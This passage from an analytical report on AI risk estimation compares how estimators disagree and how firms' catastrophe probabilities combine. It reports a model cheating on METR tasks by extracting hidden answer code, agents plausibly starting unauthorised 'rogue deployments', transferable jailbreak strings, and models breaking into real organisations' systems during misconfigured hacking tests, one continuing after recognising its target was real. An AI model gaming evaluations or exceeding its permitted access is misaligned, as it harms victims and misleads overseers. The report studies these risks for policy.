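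A developer could also put the probability in the claim itself. It would argue that the chance of harm above a stated number of dollars or deaths is at most, say, 1% a year, rather than that a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer might be able to support a weaker claim like this with more confidence. An estimator could compare this limit with those other firms claim, but would still need to account for the chance that the argument is wrong. With 95% confidence in a 1% limit, the overall yearly chance of harm could be almost 6% if harm were certain whenever the argument was wrong.

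## Whether different estimators reach the same number

No one appears to have published a study in which several competent teams independently estimate the yearly probability of a defined catastrophe from the same frontier AI model and documents. The spread of their answers would show how much an estimate depends on who makes it.

Two projects came fairly close to testing whether different estimators agree. In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models for signs of misalignment, but each company used its own tests and neither converted the results into a probability of harm. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, but could not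 make them highly robust. METR was the only assessor, so the report cannot show whether different assessors would agree about the same company. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies.

### Three results from one set of runs

Even a single team can get very different numbers from the same data. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

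| Scoring of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest result is at least 24 times the lowest, although nobody disagrees about what the model did. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when measuring whether the model can do the work as set. Someone worried about hacking might give the model some credit for cheating, because breaking into a test environment takes skill, but that skill isn't evidence that the model could complete a 270-hour task.

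METR considered none of the three numbers robust, but still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Two teams could therefore agree on whether a model meets the threshold and still report time horizons that differ by a factor of 24. The problem may be growing, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

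### Anthropic and METR on the same models

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said its models had not reached its threshold for automated research, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. It then let METR investigate for 11 weeks with extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

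The table lists several people's estimates of the speed-up, from The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| What the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | at least 1.5 |
| An earlier estimate without the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
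| METR, from Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic staff, on their own productivity | about 12 |

The rows don't all measure the same thing. Employees may work twelve times as fast while the company's progress only doubles, because experiments still take time to run. Excluding the productivity figure, the estimates range from 1.15 to 3, which is close agreement for this subject. But Anthropic's threshold lies inside that range, so assessors with similar estimates can disagree about whether it has been crossed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

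Assessors must also choose how much of the speed-up to credit to AI. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was about 80%. An assessor who counted only that part would get a speed of about 1.7 instead of 1.9.

A third team couldn't repeat the work using only the public evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with full access might have reached a different figure.

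METR and Anthropic are not fully independent assessors. When METR criticised Anthropic's February report, Anthropic prepared changes, and METR (2026) published an updated review that anticipated them. This probably improved the report, but it also makes later agreement between the two weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. Anthropic's August report also included a review by Claude, although the report assessed Claude models.

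### Several teams and one ammonia store

Chemical engineers have tested whether different teams reach the same risk estimate, but no equivalent test exists for AI. Between 1988 and 1990, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised a benchmark exercise in which eleven teams from several countries used their own methods to analyse the risk from the same ammonia storage facility. *Uncertainties in Chemical Risk Assessment* (Amendola, Contini and Ziomas, 1992) reports that the teams' estimates differed by orders of magnitude.

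About ten years later, seven teams analysed an ammonia storage site for a project called ASSURANCE. The coordinators compared the analyses step by step to find where they diverged. In the project's final report, Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) describe large differences in how often teams expected the same accident to happen. The teams agreed more closely on how serious the main hazards were. The ranking of accidents could change completely depending on whether a team considered probabilities or only consequences.

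Errors multiply here, as they do in the cyber calculation. Analysts choose a failure rate for a pipe, a size for the leak and a model of how the gas spreads. If reasonable choices at each step differ by a factor of five, two teams' estimates can differ by a factor of 125.

These teams had better evidence than anyone who estimates AI risk. Ammonia has known properties, pipes and valves have failure records, and the plant stayed the same while the teams studied it. It would be surprising if estimates of a catastrophe from a new AI model agreed more closely than theirs did. But no one has measured the spread of AI estimates, so we can't tell from this comparison how large it would be.

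The exercises also measured how much the teams disagreed, not how wrong they were. Nobody knows the true accident rate of one ammonia store, so the most extreme team may have been right. The analysts had no stake in the answer, while AI developers mostly estimate the risk of their own products.

### Banks with identical portfolios

International rules set how much capital a bank must hold against its risks, and let many large banks calculate those risks with their own models. A lower estimate lets a bank hold less capital, which usually raises shareholders' returns. The Basel Committee, which writes these rules, has tested the models by giving different banks the same imaginary investments to assess.

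The Basel Committee asked 15 banks to calculate the capital they would need for the same set of trading portfolios, and published the results in 2013 as *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for market risk*. For the most diversified portfolio, the answers ranged from €13.4 million to €34.2 million, a factor of about 2.6. Part of the difference arose because some banks' supervisors impose larger safety multipliers than others.

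In a second study that year, on lending, the Committee gave 32 banks a common list of governments, banks and companies, and compared the banks' estimates of each borrower's chance of default and the resulting loss. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but differed on how risky they were. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, these differences could move the ratio by up to two percentage points either way, although most banks were within one point.

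In both fields, analysts agreed more closely on how risks ranked than on how large they were. If that pattern holds for AI, estimators might agree that model A is more dangerous than model B, while their estimates of each model's risk differ by a factor of a hundred. A ranking is enough to decide which model to inspect first, but calculating the total risk requires knowing the size of each.

The banks' spread of 2.6 is much smaller than the chemical teams' spread because banks have years of daily prices, rules that define exactly what loss and period to calculate, and supervisors who approve each model. AI developers could copy the common definitions and the supervision, but they have no comparable data on catastrophes.

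In banking, the closest counterpart to an AI catastrophe is operational risk, which includes fraud, failed computer systems and lawsuits. Its worst losses are rare and enormous. For years the Basel Committee let banks model this risk themselves. It ended this when it completed its reforms in 2017, partly because the results were so hard to compare. Banks now use a standard formula based on the size of their business and, in many countries, their past losses.

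### Fixing the scenarios and the inputs

If teams disagree because they choose different scenarios and inputs, a regulator could choose these for everyone. The Netherlands did so for chemical sites by prescribing the failure rates and the software for official risk calculations, so consultants who follow the rules should get nearly the same answer.

Anterola and colleagues propose something similar for AI, a shared measurement procedure to go with their common minimum thresholds. They would eventually replace their assumed inputs with incident data, audited measurements of safeguards and expert panels' estimates. The procedure would have to be very specific, because they estimated the success rate of an attack on a large firm at 60% by one reasonable method and 8.4% by another.

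Estimators who use the same inputs will disagree less, but their estimates won't necessarily be more accurate. Suppose a calculation multiplies three inputs, and experts' values for each differ by up to a factor of ten. If the experts choose all three values, their results can differ by a factor of 1,000. If a regulator sets two of them, the results can differ by at most a factor of ten, but the regulator's values could still make every result wrong by a factor of 100.

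This is less of a problem when comparing firms. If every firm uses the same number of would-be attackers and that number is three times too high, each firm's estimate of harm is three times too high, but the ratios between the estimates are still correct. Developers have no special knowledge of how many people would attempt an attack, so it seems sensible to use the same values for every firm for this and other inputs that describe the world, and let each developer supply only the inputs that describe its models and safeguards.

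### Weighting experts by their record

Some inputs will have to come from experts, who differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Roger Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) describes his method for measuring this. Alongside the questions of interest, each expert answers about ten calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which the true answer should fall below 5%, 50% and 95% of the time, respectively.

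The organisers count how often the true answers fall in each of these four bands and compare the observed shares s with the expected shares p, using

2N Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of calibration questions. For a perfectly calibrated expert, this quantity roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance.

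Suppose one expert answers ten questions, and the true answer falls in each of the two middle bands five times. The formula gives 2.1, and the calibration score is about 0.55. For a second expert, the true answer is below the low value three times, above the high value three times, and in each middle band twice. The formula gives 15.0, and the score is about 0.002. Cooke weights each expert by the calibration score multiplied by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, since anyone can be right with a wide enough range. Experts who score below a cut-off get no weight. The second expert would have almost no influence here, even if they were famous or confident.

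Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021) examined 530 experts who had answered 580 calibration questions in real studies. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights improved predictions by 46% over averaging their middle values, and weighting the experts by performance raised the improvement to 65%. So a panel gets much of the benefit by asking for ranges and combining them with equal weights.

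Calibration would have helped SaferAI's team, whose cyber experts differed widely in how well their ranges matched the distance between their estimates and the group's. Organisers could easily come up with good calibration questions for AI, such as how many ransomware attacks will occur in the next quarter or what a completed but unpublished trial found. Forecasters in effect answered such a question when they predicted that 27% of AI-assisted novices would finish the core laboratory tasks. The actual figure was 5.2%.

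Skill on such questions may not carry over to catastrophes. A virologist who correctly predicts novices' success in a laboratory may know nothing about how many people want to start an epidemic. No set of ten questions can show whether someone distinguishes a yearly probability of one in 10,000 from one in a million, because neither event is likely to occur while anyone is checking the forecasts. Calibration therefore seems most useful for the parts of a risk model that produce frequent results, and least useful for a single overall probability of disaster.

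### Outside panels

Outsiders, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's panels on biological risk, can estimate the risk without a developer's interest in a low answer. In 2022 the same institute ran a larger tournament in which experts and superforecasters spent months debating long-term dangers and could earn money for persuasive arguments. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

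A follow-up study recruited people because they disagreed. The concerned group's final median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12%. Selecting participants this way produces a wider gap than a typical panel would show. But both groups had read the same material and discussed it for weeks, so the gap was not mainly due to missing information.

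Neither project asked about one company's models over one year, a narrower and perhaps easier question. Still, these results suggest that the choice of panel could affect the estimate as much as any fact about the model. A regulator could limit this effect by setting the membership rules in advance and using the same panel for every firm.

An EU-funded consortium is developing methods for the AI Office to assess chemical and biological risks from advanced models. Before any developer has to use its method, the consortium could run the missing test at modest cost by giving the method to two or three separate teams and checking whether they reach the same number.

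### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside panels usually lack access to a developer's private evidence. In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic says six people from METR are getting "employee-like" access, which covers its offices and research staff.

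METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also proposes a common method, which covers three subjects: what a developer's incidents reveal about misalignment, whether its internal agents could do serious harm without detection, and how much AI is speeding up its research. By November 2025, METR (2025) was already planning to assess each company as a whole and combine the results into public assessments of the industry. If one organisation applied the same method to every company, the estimates would be much easier to compare, but any mistake in the method would affect all of them and might go unnoticed without a second assessor.

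Outside evaluators need the companies' consent for access. Mother Jones contrasts this arrangement with the strict independence standards for bank examiners. METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it computing credits and access to their models. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions, but cautions against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

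The four companies in the pilot had no right to approve the final report, but any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its private information. Such withdrawals could bias an industry-wide estimate. If ten companies took part and the two with the worst results withdrew, readers would see eight reassuring assessments and might never learn that two were missing. METR also acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected some decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment.

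### A floor under the firm's own figure

The Basel Committee's answer to low estimates was a floor. Under the reforms of 2017, a bank may still use its own models for many risks, but the total it reports can't fall below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. If the formula gives €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. (This is a different kind of floor from Anterola and colleagues' minimum thresholds.)

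A regulator could apply the same rule to AI. Each developer would calculate its own risk, and the regulator would use either that figure or 72.5% of the result from a public formula, whichever is higher. This would remove most of the benefit of using an optimistic risk model.

But someone would first have to write the formula. Bank regulators could base theirs on long records of defaults and losses. A rough formula for cybercrime might start from surveys of victims. A formula for epidemics or loss of control would rely almost entirely on judgement.

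The effect of a floor also depends on how widely the estimates differ. When banks' answers differ by a factor of two or three, a floor corrects the lowest ones and leaves the rest alone. But if an AI formula gave a yearly probability of one in 1,000 and a developer calculated one in 100,000, the floor would raise the developer's figure to about one in 1,380, and its own calculation would have almost no effect. The developer would also gain little by improving its safeguards, unless the formula took them into account. A lower floor, such as a tenth of the formula's result, would let the figures reflect more of the real differences between firms, but also more wishful thinking.

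### Whether to use numbers at all

Given this much disagreement, some specialists would not yet base decisions mainly on probabilities. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds, but think current estimates are too unreliable to determine whether a company may release a model. They would have companies choose a tolerable level of risk, use risk models to work out which capabilities would exceed it, and rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds. Risk estimates could also inform a release decision directly, as one consideration among several.

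The Frontier Model Forum is more doubtful. It contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators have data and understand how aircraft fail. It says AI has no comparable history, may fail in new ways, and interacts with society in ways that are hard to model. It therefore prefers capability thresholds until better methods exist.

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer draw the opposite conclusion from the same lack of knowledge. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligent AI to end in disaster by default. They reviewed five companies' frameworks and found no provision for estimating probabilities. They argue that a framework should lead to estimates of the chance that a company fails to anticipate a dangerous capability, fails to detect it or can't contain it, with wide ranges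 where understanding is poor. In their view, a company that leaves out these estimates implies that any risk its framework doesn't address is small enough to ignore.

They also answer the objection that critics would attack any published number, saying that drawing such criticism is largely the purpose of publishing one. This is persuasive for public debate, but it doesn't make the numbers suitable for adding, since a number can be useful in debate and still be wrong by a factor of 100.

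SaferAI argues that capability thresholds hide why people disagree about risk. Two people who disagree about whether ASL-3 safeguards are sufficient may assign very different probabilities to a disaster, or they may agree on a 5% chance and disagree about whether that is acceptable. SaferAI therefore prefers even a poor explicit estimate to an implicit one. It cites nuclear power, where early estimates led experts to publish their methods and improve them.

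The American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was valuable for finding weak points in reactors, even though its totals did not deserve much trust. It estimated how likely a reactor meltdown was and what the consequences would be. In 1978 a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The regulator then withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a small loss of coolant, which operators' mistakes made worse. The study had pointed out the importance of this kind of accident.

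None of these authors asks a regulator to approve or block a model on the strength of one number. They disagree mainly about whether companies should publish uncertain estimates now. Experts in general seem undecided. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 specialists to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers drew the largest share of neutral answers, 32%. The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds had the highest average rating, 1.56.

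Private-sector participants were less supportive than others of companies basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. They averaged −0.08, while the other participants averaged 0.70. The gap is a rough estimate because only about a fifth of the respondents who named their sector worked in the private sector.

### The pull towards low estimates

Both sides of the dispute worry that companies will underestimate their own risk. Koessler and colleagues list this among the arguments against risk thresholds, because a limit gives a company a reason to produce a number just below it. Collman and colleagues believe the incentive to understate risk already explains why companies publish no numbers, since an honest total might frighten investors and lawmakers. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the statement that conflicts of interest can influence the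 setting of thresholds had the second-highest average, 1.54.

No one can yet measure this bias for AI, but economists have measured it for banks. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studied loans in Germany and found that banks systematically underreported risk once their own models determined their capital requirements. The banks with the most to gain underreported the most. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared banks that had lent to the same borrower through a shared loan and found that banks with less capital tended to report a lower risk for that borrower than their partners did.

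These banks used approved models, answered to supervisors with legal powers, and faced defaults that would eventually expose a bad estimate. AI developers face weaker checks, and a developer that understates the yearly chance of a catastrophe by a factor of 100 will probably never see an event that proves it wrong. Even an honest team can produce a biased estimate. If it makes twenty defensible but convenient choices that each lower the estimate by 10%, it will report about an eighth of the risk it would otherwise have reported.

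A regulator could look for the bias as Plosser and Santos did, by asking each developer to estimate the risk from a rival's model as well as its own. Rivals might exaggerate the risk, and all developers have some interest in making the industry look safe. But if a company put its own risk at one in 100,000 and three competitors with the same evidence put it near one in 1,000, the regulator would know to send an independent team to that company first.

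## Adding the firms' probabilities

Even if every developer published an undisputed figure for the same harm, period and baseline, with its safeguards taken into account, the right way to combine the figures would depend on what they measure. Expected harms can be added directly, but probabilities of causing at least one catastrophe in a year generally can't. Adding medians or cautious upper estimates can give a total that is wrong by a factor of two or more.

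### Expected harms and the chance of any catastrophe

Suppose two firms each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people. Each firm's expected toll is 100 deaths a year, so their combined toll is 200. That total is the same whether the disasters always strike in the same year (a 1% chance of 20,000 deaths) or never do (a 2% chance of 10,000), so adding expected tolls doesn't require knowing how the disasters are related.

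Anterola and colleagues add expected harms in this way over ten kinds of cyberattack, for a total of $67.9 billion. They treat the chances of success in different kinds of attack as independent, but the total doesn't depend on that assumption. It would still be the right average if one new hacking tool made all ten kinds surge in the same year. An exceptionally bad year would then be more likely, which the average doesn't show.

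The firms' figures can be added if two conditions hold. First, each harm must be counted in only one firm's figure. This fails when two firms' models are close substitutes and both firms count the same attackers. Second, the harms must not make each other worse. If hospitals could treat the victims of one attack but not of two at once, simultaneous attacks would cause extra deaths that neither firm's estimate includes.

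The chance of at least one catastrophe works differently. Write p₁, p₂ and so on for each firm's yearly probability. Adding them counts a year with two firms' catastrophes twice, although it is only one year with a catastrophe, so the true probability can't exceed the sum. It also can't be lower than the largest single probability, because any year in which the riskiest firm causes a catastrophe is a year with at least one. For n firms, this gives

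largest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

If the firms are independent, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is the product of their separate chances of not causing one. For ten firms at 1% each, that is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one catastrophe. The table shows how the combined chance changes with the size of the risk.

| Yearly chance for each of ten firms | Catastrophes always coincide | Independent | Never in the same year |
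|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.996% | 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 50% |

The last column may look artificial, but it would apply if governments shut down the whole industry after the first catastrophe.

When the firms' probabilities are small, the chance that at least one fails is nearly the same whether their failures are independent or never coincide. The chance is lower if the firms tend to fail together, but with ten firms, by at most a factor of ten. Estimators can disagree about a single firm by much more than that. The range is narrower when one firm's probability is much larger than the others'. If one firm is at 1% and nine are at 0.01% each, the total lies between 1% and 1.09%, whatever the dependence.

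### One fault at several firms

Most real cases probably lie between full independence and complete overlap. Reliability engineers often handle this by splitting each component's failure rate into an independent part and a part due to causes shared with other components. They call the shared fraction the beta factor.

Suppose a fifth of each firm's 1% comes from one fault that would strike all ten firms. The shared fault then has a yearly probability of 0.2%, and each firm has a further 0.8% of its own. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

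1 − 0.998 × 0.992¹⁰ = 7.9%

| Share of each firm's risk from the shared fault | At least one catastrophe | All ten in the same year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| One fifth | 7.9% | 0.2% |
| One half | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

A shared fault lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year, but the expected number of firms that cause one is still 0.1 a year in every row. The shared fault concentrates the catastrophes in fewer, much worse years. All ten firms failing in the same year becomes a realistic possibility, whereas it would be practically impossible if their failures were independent.

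The simple split assumes that the shared fault always causes a catastrophe at every firm. More often, a fault only makes a catastrophe possible, and whether one follows depends on each firm's models. Suppose the fault has a 2% yearly probability and then leads to a catastrophe at any given firm one time in ten. Each firm's share of risk from the fault is still 0.2%, but a catastrophe may now happen at some firms and not others. If the fault occurs, the chance of a catastrophe at one or more of the ten firms is 65%. The total rises from 7.9% to 8.9%, close to the figure for independent firms.

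The firms' risks can also be correlated because the firms might all be wrong about the same thing. Most frontier developers train their models by broadly similar methods. Suppose there is a 10% chance that those methods produce dangerously misaligned models, in which case every firm has a 10% yearly risk of catastrophe, and a 90% chance that they are harmless. Each firm would correctly report a yearly risk of 1%. With ten firms, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be 10% of 65%, or 6.5%, even though no single accident involves more than one firm.

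Attack methods also carry over from one firm's models to another's. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues built strings of text that defeated the safeguards of small open models, and found that many of the same strings also worked against commercial chatbots from several companies. The weakness was only partly shared, since the strings worked much better on some chatbots than on others. Developers also rent computing power from some of the same cloud companies and hire some of the same outside evaluators. A mistake by a shared evaluator usually makes several firms' risk estimates wrong at once but doesn't cause their models to fail at the same time. In 2026, however, one evaluator's mistake led to break-ins by several firms' models.

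### The break-ins during Irregular's tests

The company Irregular tests models' hacking abilities for several developers. Its tests include capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated computer and find hidden text. Between late July and September 2026, four developers disclosed that during Irregular's tests their models had broken into real organisations' systems.

| Developer | Disclosed | What its models did |
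|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Broke into three organisations |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Exploited a real website that shared the fictional target's name |
| Meta | 5 August | Exploited a flaw in an outside company's service |
| Google | 18 September | Got into three companies' systems, partly by guessing passwords |

The accounts agree that the main cause was a misconfigured test environment, but they differ somewhat about who was responsible. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company told its models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed left them with access. OpenAI also describes a misconfiguration and adds that Irregular notified it on 29 July. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to *Meta AI model hacks outside company during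 security test* (Hamit, 2026), while Anthropic attributed the fault to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular.

TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* quotes Irregular as saying that Google's case "does not represent a materially separate incident". Irregular has an interest in describing several failures as one, but the developers' descriptions of the open internet connection support its claim.

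The press accounts disagree about dates. TechRadar suggests Google's incident, in May, may have been the first, and puts the others in early July. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, dates all the incidents to May. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and traced its earliest incident to April, so its date is the most reliable for its own models. The fault, or repeated instances of it, therefore went unnoticed for about three months.

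The estimated rate depends heavily on whether these break-ins, of which there were at least eight, are counted separately. If they were independent, eight in a year would suggest an underlying rate of roughly 3 to 16 a year, at 95% confidence. If they are counted as one configuration fault, the rate of such faults could be anything from one every 40 years to nearly six a year. Constantin argues that four developers independently losing control would be evidence about model capability, while one bad test environment is evidence about how suppliers are managed.

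Even the number of victims is uncertain, because both companies' models may have attacked the same website. In one of Anthropic's incidents, as in OpenAI's, the fictional target shared its name with a real site, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) mentions only one such scenario. If it was the same site, adding the two disclosures would count one victim twice.

But the incidents weren't fully shared, since the models behaved differently once they were online. Claude Opus 4.7 continued after correctly noting in its written reasoning that its target was real. A newer Anthropic model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real, and Google says its model stopped in all three cases. This resembles the calculation in which a shared fault creates an opportunity and each firm's model determines what happens next.

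The developers' earlier clean records were also connected. Anthropic began checking its transcripts only after OpenAI disclosed its break-in at Hugging Face, which had a different cause. In June, nobody had yet looked closely enough to find break-ins at Irregular, so an outsider would have been wrong to treat four developers with none reported as four separate pieces of reassuring evidence.

One fix can also protect several firms at once. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests and won't restore it until it has a new way to contain them. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular considers internet access necessary to test hacking abilities fully, so the company may be reluctant to keep it off permanently.

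If these eight break-ins and the one at Hugging Face were the whole record, the shared fault would account for eight-ninths of it, far more than the one-fifth assumed earlier. Counting other incidents, such as the one OpenAI reported during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, would lower that share, and a share of break-ins during tests doesn't translate directly into a share of catastrophes. Still, the events of summer 2026 would be hard to explain if the firms' risks were independent.

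### Medians, means and upper estimates

Developers might also report different statistics for the same uncertain quantity. Suppose an assessor thinks each of ten firms has a yearly risk that is equally likely to be above or below 0.1% (the median) and has a 5% chance of exceeding 1% (the 95th percentile).

If the uncertainty is lognormal, the mean can be calculated from each firm's median of 0.1% and upper estimate of 1%. The spread parameter σ is ln(1 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 1.645, or about 1.4. The mean is the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), or about 2.7 times the median, so each firm's mean risk is 0.27%. The same beliefs about the ten firms therefore give a total of 1% if the medians are added, 2.7% if the means are added, and 10% if the upper estimates are added.

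The mean is the figure to add, because it is the right probability for a single year when the underlying rate is uncertain, and means add correctly whether or not the errors are related. The other two statistics add correctly only in a special case.

| Statistic | Sum of the ten firms' figures | True value for the total, if errors are unrelated | True value for the total, if errors are fully shared |
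|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | about 2% | 1% |
| Mean | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 95th percentile | 10% | about 6% | 10% |

When errors are unrelated, some of the ten firms will probably be much riskier than their medians, which raises the median of the total to about 2%. All ten are very unlikely to be near their upper estimates, so the sum of those estimates is too pessimistic. When errors are fully shared, for example because every assessor used the same wrong number of attackers, all ten estimates are too high or too low together. The medians then sum to the median of the total, and the upper estimates sum to its upper estimate.

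A regulator who received a mixture would be worse off. If five of these identical firms reported medians and five reported upper estimates, the total would be 5.5%, which is not a median, mean or upper estimate of the combined risk. The firms that reported upper estimates would also appear ten times as dangerous as the others.

The gap between mean and median grows quickly with uncertainty. If the upper estimate is 100 times the median instead of ten times, the lognormal mean is about 50 times the median. The mean then depends heavily on the shape of the curve's far end, where nobody has data. If the median were 0.1%, more than half of the calculated mean would come from probabilities above 100%, so the person making the estimate would need a different curve.

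Some caution is still sensible. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting thresholds with enough margin to cover uncertainty in both the risk and the safeguards. It notes that estimates for rare catastrophes may give "a very broad plausible range" instead of a clear line. To get a total, the regulator should add the firms' means first and then apply one margin. In the example with unrelated errors, the 95th percentile is almost four times the mean for a single firm, but only a little more than twice the mean for all ten together.

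### Several reactors and several hazards

Nuclear regulators have dealt with both problems for longer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for accidents that damage the reactor core is one in 10,000 a year for each reactor. More than 90 reactors operate in the United States, so if each were exactly at the benchmark, the country could expect one such accident about every hundred years. In most such accidents, the containment building should keep nearly all the radioactive material inside.

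Studying one reactor at a time also misses accidents that affect several. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the backup power supplies at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its six reactors melted down. The International Atomic Energy Agency has since published methods for analysing the reactors on a site together. They separate single-reactor accidents from multi-reactor ones and count each accident only once.

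If two reactors at a site each have a core-damage risk of one in 10,000 a year, and a tenth of that risk comes from causes that would damage both, the yearly chance of an accident at the site is 1.9 in 10,000. Adding the two figures gives 2.0, which is close enough for most purposes. But an accident at both reactors could release much more radioactive material, so the analyst still has to estimate its consequences separately.

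Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets site-wide targets for the risk of death to a member of the public, however many reactors the site has. Its target for accidents that would kill 100 or more people also covers the whole site, with a basic level of one in 100,000 a year and an objective of one in ten million. This would be a useful model for AI, where the "site" could be all the models a company runs or a supplier that several companies share.

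The other problem is that some estimates are more cautious than others. A reactor's total risk comes from internal faults, fires, floods, earthquakes and other hazards. Analysts may have a detailed model of internal faults but use deliberately pessimistic shortcuts for fires. Suppose they put internal faults at two in 100,000 a year and fires at five in 100,000, but a realistic figure for fires would be one in 100,000. Their total for the two is seven in 100,000, when a realistic total is three. Their estimates also make fires look more dangerous than internal faults, so the operator might spend its money on the wrong repairs.

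The Commission's guidance on uncertainty, NUREG-1855, warns that a plain sum can mislead in this way. It asks analysts to check which hazards contribute most to the total and how cautious each estimate is, and to refine the important estimates before relying on the result. The Commission compares mean values with its benchmarks.

The same difficulty would arise with AI developers. One company might estimate cyber risk from test results but treat biological risk as severe because it can't rule out severe harm. The total could be an upper limit if every entry were at least as high as the realistic figure, but it couldn't show which risk or company to deal with first.

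### Catastrophes missing from the list

A sum includes only the dangers someone thought to estimate. If all ten firms leave out the same scenario, adding their figures won't reveal the omission.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reduce it. The paper divides catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". One group would write detailed stories about how AI could cause a catastrophe. A separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. The organisers would publish the story and the estimates, update the total and commission another story.

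Carpenter and colleagues base their approach on an exercise that the US Treasury runs for terrorism insurance. One of its scenarios is a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. The scenario specifies the wind and the neighbourhoods downwind, and insurers calculate what they would have to pay. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues sketch a scenario in which a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreads it in 20 New York subway cars.

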